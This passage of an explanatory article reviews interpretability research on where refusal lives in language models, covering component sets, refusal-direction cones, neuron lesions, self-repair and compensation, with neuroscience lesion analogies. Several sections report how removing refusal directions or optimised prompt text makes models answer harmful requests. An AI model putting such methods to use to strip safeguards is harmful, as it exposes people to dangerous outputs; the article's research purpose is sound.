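| Phi-4 Mini | 11 of 29 | 38% | 97% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 of 35 | 29% | 101% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 11 of 39 | 28% | 91% | 34.6% |

Siu and colleagues call these sets sufficient, meaning that intervening on them is enough to stop refusal. In the usual terms, however, this is evidence that each set is necessary for refusal, because the model mostly stops refusing without its contribution.

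In normal runs, the sets supplied only 50% to 63% of the direction. The rest came from components that each contributed too little for the search to keep them. So components outside the set can supply much of the signal without supplying enough for a refusal, as in the example with 20 components.

Siu and colleagues interpret the 34.6% in Qwen as a sign of redundancy, but for some requests the figures suggest the opposite. Qwen gave harmful replies to 85.5% of the requests when the team removed the direction from the set, and to about a third when they removed it from the other 28 components. Those figures total more than 100%, so at least 18% of the requests must have drawn harmful replies in both tests. Unless the intact model already answered those requests, it needed both groups of components to refuse them.

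The sets are also not unique. On 55% to 73% of the steps in the second stage of the search, two or more components were practically tied for removal. When the team broke ties at random, 8 to 12 components appeared in all four runs for a given model, and another 3 to 9 appeared in only some. Depending on the stopping rule, the sets contained 20% to 56% of the upstream components. Under one of these rules, the rate of harmful replies in Qwen was 69% instead of 89%, although the paper describes the effect as stable to within about five points across the rules.

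Siu and colleagues also report that the signal occupies only about half the coordinates of the residual stream, since the largest 51% to 54% of them hold 95% of the direction's squared length. This is weak evidence of a location, because a direction with entries drawn at random from a normal distribution would need about 55%. As a control, they rotated the direction at random, which almost eliminated the effect. But a randomly rotated direction is a random direction, and removing a random direction rarely does much.

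### Is a third of the network a location?

A third of the upstream components can count as a location for refusal if the other two-thirds cannot produce refusal and that third does not also perform every other function of the model. Gemma and Phi-4 Mini meet the first condition, since the remaining components had almost no effect, but Mistral and Qwen meet it less well.

The best evidence on the second condition comes from Phi-4 Mini. Removing the direction from all its upstream components lowered its score by 22.4 points on the MMLU exam questions and by 28.1 on the GSM8K arithmetic problems. Removing it from only the set, in about half the coordinates, lowered the scores by 2.0 and 1.4 points. Most of the damage therefore came from parts of the lesion that were not needed to stop refusal. In the other three models, neither lesion lowered either score by more than three points.

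The blocks in a set also contribute differently. The attention blocks wrote much more strongly along the direction for harmful requests than for harmless ones, whereas the MLP blocks wrote similar amounts for both. In Qwen, two MLP blocks in the set scored negative for their contribution to the difference between harmful and harmless requests, yet leaving either out weakened the lesion. This can happen if a block writes 5 units for harmful requests and 7 for harmless ones. Its score is 5 − 7 = −2, but it still adds 5 units towards refusing a harmful request.

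Lashley faced a similar question about the rat's cortex. He derived two principles from his maze experiments. The first, mass action, is that the loss of function depends on how much tissue a lesion removes. The second, equipotentiality, is that any part of a region can do the work of the whole region. If both principles held fully for a function, it would have no location within the region.

In Phi-4 Mini, intervening on 11 components had almost the full effect on refusal, while intervening on the other 18 had almost none, so the amount of damage cannot explain the result. Equipotentiality may still hold on a small scale, among the components that replaced one another from run to run.

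A classic objection to Lashley was that a rat can find its way through a maze by sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own movements. A small lesion may remove one of these aids, and a larger lesion removes more. Performance can then fall as lesion size increases, which looks like mass action, even if each sense has a precise location. A test set that mixes requests about fraud, weapons and hate speech could produce the same illusion in a language model if different components recognise different kinds of harm. Scoring each lesion separately for each kind of request would reveal this.

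### More than one direction

The refusal direction may not be unique either. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of subtracting one average from another. They looked for directions that, when removed or added, had much the same effects that Arditi and colleagues had required of theirs.

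Removing the optimised directions had fewer side effects. Removing the difference-in-means direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score from 61.1% to 52.8%, while removing the optimised one lowered it only to 56.7%. Across seven models, optimisation reduced the drop by about 40% on average. Some of the TruthfulQA drop that Arditi and colleagues found was therefore probably avoidable damage, not the loss of a function that refusal shares.

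The team then looked for whole regions of refusal directions. They took perpendicular directions b₁ to bₙ and allowed every mixture of them with no negative weights:

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0 and at least one above 0

Such a region is called a cone. If b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. It includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8).

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions that controlled refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They tested 256 directions from each cone. Some directions controlled refusal better than others, and the weakest became less effective as the team added dimensions. This happened sooner in smaller models.

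A cone does not have to mean several refusal mechanisms. Suppose a model decides whether to refuse from a single direction s. A harmful request has 1 unit along s, a harmless one has none, and the model refuses at 0.6 or more. Take two perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to s:

- Removing either one from a harmful request takes away cos² 45° = 0.5 units. That leaves 0.5, so the model complies.
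- Adding 1 unit of either one to a harmless request supplies cos 45° ≈ 0.71 units, so the model refuses.

Both directions, and every direction between them, pass both tests, although the model uses only one signal. The same explanation fails for three perpendicular directions at equal angles to s. Removing one of them leaves 0.67 units, while adding one supplies only 0.58, so no threshold gives the right result in both tests. The larger cones are therefore better evidence of something more complicated than a single signal. The calculation is only a guide, because real models transform the signal from layer to layer.

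### Directions that do not affect each other

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, as in the earlier example of a layer that copies a harm signal into a refusal signal. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, removed each in turn, and tracked the other on 128 harmful requests. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

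They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the cosine between the model's activations and the other unchanged in every layer. With x for the normal activation at a layer and x₋μ for the activation at the same layer when μ has been removed throughout the model, the first half of the condition is

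cos(x, λ) = cos(x₋μ, λ)

The second half is the same with λ and μ swapped.

The cosine measures the fraction of an activation's length that lies along a direction. If x = (3, 4), removing the first coordinate leaves (0, 4). The cosine with the second axis rises from 0.8 to 1, although the amount along that axis is still 4. This effect matters less in a real model, where one direction usually accounts for a small part of an activation with thousands of dimensions.

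When the team added this condition to their search, they found several more directions that approximately satisfied it. Each tended to be less effective than the one before, but all worked much better than random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four of them together stopped refusal more effectively than removing the difference-in-means direction.

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms produce refusal. The combined lesion works better than any single lesion, which shows that the directions are not just copies of one another. But the same result would occur if each direction carried part of one total, as in an ADDER circuit. Distinguishing independent mechanisms from parts of one total would require evidence that the directions respond to different requests or depend on different components.

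Optimisation also makes the result harder to interpret, because the search can select any feature of the network that meets its conditions, including a pathway the model rarely uses. Wang and Veitch's optimised edits controlled truthfulness through heads that showed no special connection with it. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this problem by showing that optimised text in the prompt could weaken one of the independent directions, after which the model answered 36% of harmful requests. The input can therefore affect that direction, but the test does not show that the model uses it in the same way for ordinary requests.

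Failing to find another direction is not conclusive either, because the model may have no more independent directions or the search may have become too difficult. All the searches also used the same target replies, which the team had generated with the difference-in-means direction. The team acknowledges that this may have prevented them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

If many directions or sets of components control refusal, a researcher can claim to have found one of them, but not the only one. The edges of a five-dimensional cone also need not correspond to five parts of refusal, since they are just the directions the search found. Directions or components that recur across searches are better evidence of a location, such as the 8 to 12 components that appeared in every run in the study by Siu and colleagues.

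### When different lesions cause the same symptom

Lesions in different places often cause the same symptom, and neurologists use lesion network mapping to look for a network that connects them. For each patient, they use brain scans of healthy people to find regions whose activity correlates with activity at the lesion site. They then look for regions that are connected to most of the lesion sites. The symptom may have a location in this network even if the lesions do not overlap, much as many separate components can write to one refusal direction.

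*Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 dispute among researchers over how specific these networks are. Critics argued that the maps for very different disorders look alike because they mostly show hubs, regions connected to much of the brain. Defenders replied that the critics had overstated the similarity.

Cui and colleagues tested the maps against chance. They moved the lesions to random places 10,000 times, preserving their size, shape and overlap, and kept only regions connected to the real lesions more often than to the random ones. The maps for visual deficits, amnesia and stuttering passed this test. No regions remained for migraine, for 100 artificial lesions, or for a mixture of lesions from ten conditions, although all three had shown high overlap before the test. The critics were right that overlap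 alone can mislead, but some of the networks seem to be specific.

Cui and colleagues also compared two related symptoms: being unaware of one's own paralysis and being unaware of one's own blindness. The maps for the two conditions shared a region associated with awareness of the body. After the team removed the overlap, what remained was mainly in the motor system for paralysis and in the visual system for blindness.

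The component sets for refusal need similar checks. In all four models that Siu and colleagues studied, the set includes five to eight consecutive MLP blocks, ending just before the chosen layer. These blocks may be specific to refusal, or may be hubs that contribute to almost any direction measured at that layer. Repeating the search with a direction for an unrelated behaviour, such as replying in French, would help distinguish the two possibilities.

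### Can single neurons have a job?

A block contains thousands of neurons, so refusal could have a more precise location than a set of blocks. Whether researchers can find that location by lesioning neurons depends partly on what single neurons do.

Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for understanding a model, because many of them respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated inputs. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a model that needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons gives each concept a pattern across many neurons. In this theory, the patterns are nearly at right angles, so they interfere with one another only slightly.

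In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B have one main function and roughly another 7% have two related functions. A famous neuron in an image model had seemed to respond to two unrelated things, cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

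Other researchers are sceptical. In the same summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University describes the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata also calls the idea a working hypothesis and notes that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations are counted and what counts as one job.

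Later work supports part of the argument. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined the outputs of neurons as well as what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once no more than about 1% of the time. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a description of a model's computations can be as compact when it uses MLP neurons as when it uses sparse autoencoder features. Researchers could then lesion the model's own neurons and avoid the errors that an autoencoder introduces.

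The two views predict different results when a researcher lesions one neuron. Suppose refusal is a pattern spread equally over 100 neurons, each of which also takes part in patterns for unrelated concepts. Removing one neuron weakens the refusal pattern by 1% and slightly damages the other patterns it takes part in. If each neuron instead has a single function, one might detect requests for forged documents and write to the refusal direction. Removing it should weaken refusal of those requests without affecting other refusals.

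Damaging a neuron with only one function could still impair two seemingly unrelated abilities. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the word "John". It contributes when the model names the author of the fourth Gospel or the password-cracking program John the Ripper. If a lesion of this neuron impaired both answers, a researcher might conclude that it handled both religion and computer security, although its function is to supply a name.

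Even if each neuron has a single job, a behaviour may not depend on any one neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. Models also use many neurons at once. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of one model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

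Lesioning a neuron may also damage fewer other concepts than removing a direction. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. If that is right, removing the refusal direction could damage other concepts that partly share it, as may have happened in Phi-4 Mini, while lesioning an MLP neuron would remove only one function. But the neuron lesion would probably affect refusal less, so researchers would have to test it on the requests that activate that neuron.

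## Do other parts take over when one is removed?

As the earlier example of a backup head showed, compensation can make a lesion understate what the damaged part was contributing:

measured loss = contribution of the part − compensation

If other parts compensate fully, lesioning a part does not change the behaviour, so the part looks unnecessary even if it produced the behaviour in every run of the intact model. A researcher who lesions one part at a time can also miss the replacement, because lesioning it has no effect while the original still works.

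### Backup heads in GPT-2

Researchers first ran into this problem in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) examined how the model completes the John and Mary sentences described earlier, in which the right next word is "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the end of the sentence. Removing all three lowered the model's preference for that name by only 5%. Heads that had contributed slightly before the lesion became the main contributors. The researchers called some of these heads backup name movers and wrote that they did not know why or how this happened.

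Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, re-examined the same heads, measuring the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Removing the three name movers lowered this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that the rise mattered, the team removed the name movers again and froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57.

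Freezing can distinguish compensation from redundancy. Suppose a model still refuses after a lesion, and some other heads have increased their output. A researcher can then freeze those heads at their pre-lesion outputs. If the model still refuses, it did not need the increase. If it stops refusing, the increase was sustaining refusal. The experiment on six heads in Llama-2 left this question open, and freezing would be one way to answer it. Freezing every other part would be a mistake, though, because some parts pass on the lesioned part's signal, and their frozen outputs would still contain it.

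Finding the backups is harder. Suppose head B adds 5 points towards refusal only when head A is missing, and head N never adds anything. In the intact model, neither B nor N adds anything, and removing either one has no effect. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on a part's activity, its influence on the output and the effect of removing only that part can always tell a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant part.

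They therefore measured the effect of removing each head twice, once with the name movers working and once without them, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking placed a randomly chosen documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model alone. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did about as much damage as removing the name movers, the figure fell to 40%, so general damage does not explain the result. The ranking was much less informative about other mechanisms. Across 12 further tests, its average rank correlation with measured compensation was only 0.12.

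### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model by ablating its layers one at a time while it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. Ablating one attention layer often made a later one contribute more. For layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the support that the model's chosen word had lost. At that rate, a layer that contributes 10 points would appear to contribute only 3 when ablated.

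Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused this compensation. Dropout switches off random units during training, which might lead a model to develop backup components. But Google DeepMind had trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so compensation must have at least one other cause.

Only some of the 70% came from layers that did more. Late MLP blocks normally pushed against the model's chosen word, and they pushed less hard after the lesion. The paper describes two simplified circuits that show why this matters. In both, a part normally writes 5 points:

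| Circuit | Part intact | Part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Another part cancels it | 5 − 5 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| A backup replaces it | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

Neither lesion changes the total, even though the part never affected the output in the first circuit and produced all of it in the second.

### Repair that nobody designed

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked how common compensation is in ordinary text. They ablated individual heads in several model families, using a million tokens of text for many of the models. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right next word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the missing 0.3 as self-repair.

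They found self-repair in every family, but it was partial on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it overcompensated, and the model did better without the head. Researchers therefore can't apply a fixed correction to ablation results, such as multiplying every loss by three.

Some of the repair came from the model rescaling the final residual stream to a standard size before it scores the possible next words. Suppose that vector is (6, 8), which has length 10, and one head supplied (3, 4) of it. Removing the head leaves (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing each vector by its length gives (0.6, 0.8) in both cases, so the lesion has no effect on the output. A real head's output is rarely so closely aligned with the rest of the stream, but Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, a figure they describe as a rough guide.

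Another source of compensation was a small number of neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier parts. If a head adds x to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, the net effect is 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3x instead of x. The neurons involved varied with the text. For one head, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

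Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair in models served a purpose. After finding the rescaling effect, they warned that many cases might be side effects of pushing a model into states that never occur in training.

They also discuss a more interesting possibility, in which each layer refines the current guess at the next word. On this view, if a name mover is missing, the name has not yet been moved, so a later head that can move it does so. As evidence, the backup heads in GPT-2 sometimes move names in ordinary text, and they start to do so in the John and Mary sentences if they receive the input that the name movers normally get. Rushing and Nanda add that some other types of head do not seem to be repaired at all.

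### Degeneracy in the brain

Neuroscientists use the term degeneracy when parts that differ in structure can do the same job. In 2002 Cathy Price and Karl Friston applied the idea to inferences from lesions. If either of two brain systems can support a task, like the heads in an OR circuit, a patient who has lost one may still perform it. They proposed combining lesion studies with brain scans, including scans of patients who can still do the task, to find out which systems those patients use.

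GPT-2's backup heads fit this description better than they fit the idea of a spare part that sits idle until another fails. They lie in different layers from most of the name movers and perform other functions on other text. Recording a lesioned model's activations is like scanning the patient, but the researcher also has a recording from before the injury.

The equivalent for refusal is to lesion the parts that carry the refusal signal and look for others that become more active.

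### Silent features that matter to refusal

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) used 861 harmful requests to study the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For each request, they looked for a set of sparse-autoencoder features whose removal turned a refusal into a harmful answer. They judged success with a classifier that detects harmful content, so pure nonsense should not have counted.

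They then checked whether the features in these sets had been active in the intact model. Many had been silent, with an activation of exactly zero on the requests for which the search had selected them. Leaving the silent features out of the lesion should have made no difference, but it did:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Different features in the lesions | 110 | 2,538 |
| Features that had been silent | 77 | 1,656 |
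| Harmful answers after the full lesion | about 603 | about 284 |
| Harmful answers with the silent features left out | 372 | 103 |

(The figures marked "about" come from the reported rates of 70% and 33%.)

Setting a value to zero when it is already zero changes nothing, so if including the silent features in the lesion changed the reply, some of them must have become active after the team removed the others. This argument for compensation does not depend on what the features mean, but it does require that they had been silent at every token where the team applied the lesion. A feature that was silent during the request but active during the reply could produce the same numbers without any compensation.

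As a control, the team removed equal numbers of randomly chosen active features. This produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma, so the selected features clearly matter more than typical ones. But this control tests the lesion as a whole. Testing the silent features separately would require removing the same active features along with a random set of silent ones. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the 77 features in Llama are special or are among the many features that become active in a damaged model.

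The feature lesions also caused general damage, at least in Llama. On a broad sample of text, the reported losses correspond to a typical next-token probability of 8.5% in the intact model, 8.5% after removing the refusal direction and 3.5% after the feature lesions. Prakash and colleagues call the loss after the feature lesions "slightly higher", which is fair for Gemma, where the probability fell from 3.3% to 2.9%, but not for Llama. The features' automatically generated descriptions also suggest general damage. Among the 110 Llama features, the team counted 22 related to punctuation and 7 related to harm, violence or safety.

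### Features that cannot see the request

Prakash and colleagues next recorded where the silent features became active. In Llama, 74% became active on system tokens, the fixed tokens that surround the user's text. About 97% of those, or about 72% of all the silent features, were active on the very first token, which marks the beginning of the text.

The first token comes before the user's request, so the model's activations there cannot depend on it. Only the lesion can change them, so when these features become active on the first token, the lesion has activated them, rather than harmful content in the request.

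Features at the first token could still affect refusal, because every later token can attend to it. Suppose a harmful request produces 8 points of refusal signal and a harmless one produces 2, and the model refuses at 5. A lesion that removes 4 points from both leaves 4 and −2, so the model answers both. If features at the first token now add 2 points to both, the totals become 6 and 0, and the model again refuses only the harmful request. These features restore refusal without detecting anything, because adding 2 points to both requests has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 3. The model detects the harmful request from the 4 points of signal that remain after the lesion.

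The team tested whether the features can promote refusal by forcing them to be active on the first token while the model answered harmless questions. When asked about meditation, Gemma called it "a serious and potentially harmful practice", and at a higher setting it said meditation was illegal and declined to answer. Llama repeated the word "no" in broken sentences. Gemma's text also broke down at high settings, and the team reports no test with randomly chosen features. The test therefore gives suggestive evidence that the features promote refusal in Gemma, but little evidence about Llama.

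The first-token problem is also less serious for Gemma. Its silent features became active on many tokens, and the first token accounted for only 16% of the activity. The features active on later tokens might respond to harm. Applying the same lesion while the model reads harmless requests would help to distinguish a backup detector of harm, which should stay silent, from a side effect of the lesion, which should still appear.

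One step in the analysis makes all these percentages uncertain. Before locating the features, the team removed only the silent ones and discarded the requests for which this had no effect. But removing a truly dormant backup alone should have no effect, so if the description is accurate, the team threw out the clearest cases of compensation and kept those in which the "silent" features already had an effect. The paper may describe the step loosely, but the tokens need recounting with the discarded requests included.

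### A force that was there all along

The discussion so far assumes that a lesion can bring idle parts into use. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) proposed that compensation doesn't require this. In their account, some parts, which they call counterweights, always oppose a signal in proportion to its strength. When a lesion weakens the signal, the counterweights oppose it less, so from the result alone it looks as if another part has started to help.

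They tested the idea on four models that had to classify statements as true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which the team calls the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict. The team set the core to a series of values and measured the contributions of 81 later directions, most of them the outputs of single neurons.

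Write d for the signal left in the core. At d = 1, the core has its normal value for the statement. At d = −1, it has its value for the opposite statement, and at d = 0 it is halfway between and favours neither verdict. The proposed law for the contribution E of a later part is

E(d) = own + g d

Here "own" is what the part contributes when the core carries no signal, and g is how strongly the part responds to the core. A part with a negative g is a counterweight, and one with a positive g is a relay, which passes the core's signal on. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a g reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The team chose the directions because their output favoured or suppressed words related to truth, so this ratio may not hold for other parts.

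For one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, own is −1.78 and g is −1.16 on true statements. In the intact model it contributes −1.78 − 1.16 = −2.94. At d = 0 it contributes −1.78, and at d = −1 it contributes −1.78 + 1.16 = −0.62. Its contribution counts against the right answer in all three cases, but a researcher who compared only the intact model with d = 0 would see a rise of 1.16 points that looks like compensation.

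### Why the type of ablation matters

Suppose a model's margin in favour of refusing has three sources. The part under study contributes 3d, some unaffected parts contribute 2, and a counterweight contributes −d:

margin = 3d + 2 − d

The intact model has a margin of 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. An ablation that leaves no signal (d = 0) reduces the margin to 2, a loss of 2, although the part directly contributed 3. A different ablation of the same part might set d to −0.5, which gives a margin of −1.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 1 and a loss of 3. If the model refuses when the margin is at least 1.5, it still refuses after the first ablation but complies after the second.

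Researchers do not usually know which value of d they have produced. Take the earlier example in which harmful requests average 7.8 along the refusal direction and harmless ones average 2.8. The halfway point is 5.3, and one unit of d is 2.5. Directional ablation sets the value to 0, so

d = (0 − 5.3) / 2.5 ≈ −2.1

This is well past the usual value for harmless requests and outside the range −1 to 1 in which Ahmad and colleagues found that their law holds. Subtracting the direction at full length lowers the value from 7.8 to 2.8, which is exactly d = −1.

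Resample ablation can be even less predictable. If half the replacement values come from harmful requests and half from harmless ones, d will be near 1 about half the time, which removes almost nothing, and near −1 otherwise. Mean ablation from a balanced set gives d = 0 on average, but not for every pair. In GPT-2, mean ablation gave one of the two name movers a d outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of the sentence pairs.

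### Slope or switch?

A single ablation cannot show whether a later part is a counterweight or a recruited backup. Change the invented example so that the unaffected parts contribute 1 instead of 2, and replace the counterweight with a backup that adds 1 point whenever d is below 0.5:

| Signal left (d) | Margin with a counterweight | Margin with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3.5 | 3.25 |
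| 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |

An ordinary ablation study compares the first row with the last, so it would give the same result for both models, which differ only in the rows between.

Ahmad and colleagues therefore fitted their lines at d = 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. They acknowledge that a curve through the same three points predicted better, so the evidence is stronger for a gradual response than for an exactly linear one.

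Even a gradual response does not completely rule out abrupt switches, because the fitted points are averages over hundreds of statement pairs. If a part switched on abruptly but at a different value of d for each pair, the average would still change smoothly. Plotting the response for each pair separately would test this.

Two other findings support the idea that the response exists before the lesion. The size of g correlated with how closely the core's output aligned with the later part's input weights, as calculated without running the model (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). The same neurons also responded in versions of the models that had not been trained to follow instructions.

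In GPT-2, the team used two of the name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads that the core could affect followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. A head already known for suppressing the word that the model is about to predict was by far the strongest (g = −0.89). Five of the others were backup name movers, with g between −0.02 and −0.13. Two more backups showed no measurable response.

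This is hard to reconcile with the idea that backups are idle spares, and some of Gong and colleagues' results also fit a standing response. Their eight backups together already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and that contribution grew as the team removed one, two and then three name movers. The freezing test can't distinguish between the two accounts because it blocks both gradual and sudden responses.

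But "counterweight" seems a poor name for some of these heads. The Qwen neuron had an opposing effect that weakened after the ablation. The backups, as a group, already helped before it and helped more afterward, which looks more like disinhibition. Both patterns give a negative g, so the law alone is not enough to distinguish them. Both also count as compensation, since other parts offset the loss, but Ahmad and colleagues dispute whether those parts were on standby before the lesion.

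### Testing the two accounts on refusal

The law has passed tests on true/false verdicts and on names in GPT-2, but nobody has reported a test on refusal. In an appendix, Ahmad and colleagues suggest that standing "safety counterweights" might be the cause if refusal partly returns after a researcher removes a refusal direction. They call this a conjecture and say that finding a part that hardly responds to the signal in the intact model but becomes active under ablation would refute it.

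The silent features in Llama and Gemma do not yet refute the conjecture, although they look like counterexamples. An autoencoder registers a feature as active only when an underlying signal exceeds a threshold. Suppose the signal is 6 − 3d and the threshold is 5. In the intact model, where d = 1, the signal is 3 and the feature is silent. At d = 0 the signal is 6 and the feature is active. The feature appears to have switched on even though the signal changed linearly with d.

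A direct test would use pairs of harmful and harmless requests with nearly the same wording. Researchers would use some of the pairs to find the parts that carry most of the refusal signal. On the remaining pairs, they would move that signal in small steps from its harmful value to its harmless one. At each step, they would record what every later part contributes to refusal for each request separately, including signals below an autoencoder's threshold. A contribution that changed steadily from the first step would support the counterweight account, while one that stayed flat and then jumped would support recruitment. Freezing the parts that changed would show whether refusal depended on them.

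Rodríguez and colleagues reduced a refusal direction in steps and reported when the model stopped refusing, but they did not report how later parts of the model responded.

A test for compensation needs a lesion that leaves later parts of the model able to respond. Directional ablation at every layer does not, because it deletes whatever those parts write along the refusal direction, so any compensation has to use another direction. This may be one reason why removing the direction stops refusal more reliably than silencing attention heads, which leaves every later part able to write more along it.

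### Changing course during a reply

The compensation described so far happens while a model computes a single token. A model can also compensate more slowly, over the course of a reply, because the tokens it has already generated affect each new one.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday subjects while adding a direction for an unrelated topic to their activations at every token. This is activation addition, not a lesion, but it raises the same question of whether the model can offset the disturbance. In one case, the team asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain probability while steering it towards the topic of body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then explained probability, with a stray reference to a law of optics.

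Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 replies. The four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. Without the added direction, no restarts occurred in 7,892 replies. The measure counts only restarts that the model puts into words, so it would miss a return to the subject that the model doesn't mention.

The model does not need to detect interference with its activations to restart, because reading the off-topic words is enough. When the team gave the off-topic openings to the same model without the added direction, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in a matched test with the direction still present. The corrections also improved the answer about 95% of the time without the direction, compared with about half the time with it.

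It is harder to explain how the model then stays on the subject while the disturbance continues. The team scored what it wrote, with the direction still present, in three situations:

| Text before the scored passage | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| An on-topic passage of matched length | 30.4 |
| The model's own restart (scored with its corrected text) | 54.5 |

Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction, which could guide the model better than a generic passage, or from parts of the model that respond to the disturbance. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero reduced successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random features did not reduce them.

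McKenzie and colleagues did not test refusal, but a model with a refusal lesion could behave similarly. It might begin to answer a harmful request, then stop and refuse as it processes its own output. A score based on the first token would record a loss of refusal, while a search for stock phrases anywhere in the reply would record no loss. Recording where the refusal begins would distinguish a model that never lost the ability from one that regained it a few sentences later with the same weights.

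## Does refusal return with further training, and what would that show?

Patients often regain abilities in the weeks after a stroke, although the dead tissue does not grow back. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* gives two possible reasons: the damaged area was never directly involved in the behaviour, or another area has taken over its function. A language model recovers only through training, so researchers can decide when recovery starts and what data the model is trained on.

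### Intact regions that stop working

A lesion can stop a distant region from working without damaging it. According to *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis*, the neurologist Constantin von Monakow began calling this diaschisis in 1902 and thought that function returned passively as the effect wore off. *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke* describes diaschisis as a drop in activity, blood flow or metabolism in intact regions connected to the damaged one. In reorganisation, by contrast, surviving circuits take on new functions, usually with practice.

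Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found a way to distinguish the two. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, until each rat had its own precise sequence of paw movements. Injecting the motor cortex with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, disrupted the sequence. Yet rats whose motor cortex had been permanently destroyed performed it normally five to ten days after surgery, with no practice in between. One rat that had failed under the drug later succeeded after its motor cortex was destroyed. Rats do need the motor cortex to learn the sequence, as Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) had found in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill*.

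Zebra finches showed the same contrast. When Otchy and colleagues silenced a brain area called Nif, adult birds sang like young birds just starting to learn. After permanent lesions of Nif, birds resumed singing two days later, and their song was close to normal.

To see what happened in between, the team destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC, an area that receives input from Nif and controls the timing of song. Spontaneous activity in HVC dropped at once, then returned with a time constant of 3.4 hours, so about 63% of the lost activity came back in that time. The song was back to normal by the second day. In a simulation, HVC could recover this way if its neurons merely adjusted their own excitability.

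The drug had therefore disrupted song largely by suddenly depriving HVC of an input. Otchy and colleagues call a circuit permissive if a behaviour depends on its activity but gets no essential information from it, and instructive if it supplies information or computation unavailable elsewhere. An immediate deficit can make a permissive circuit look instructive.

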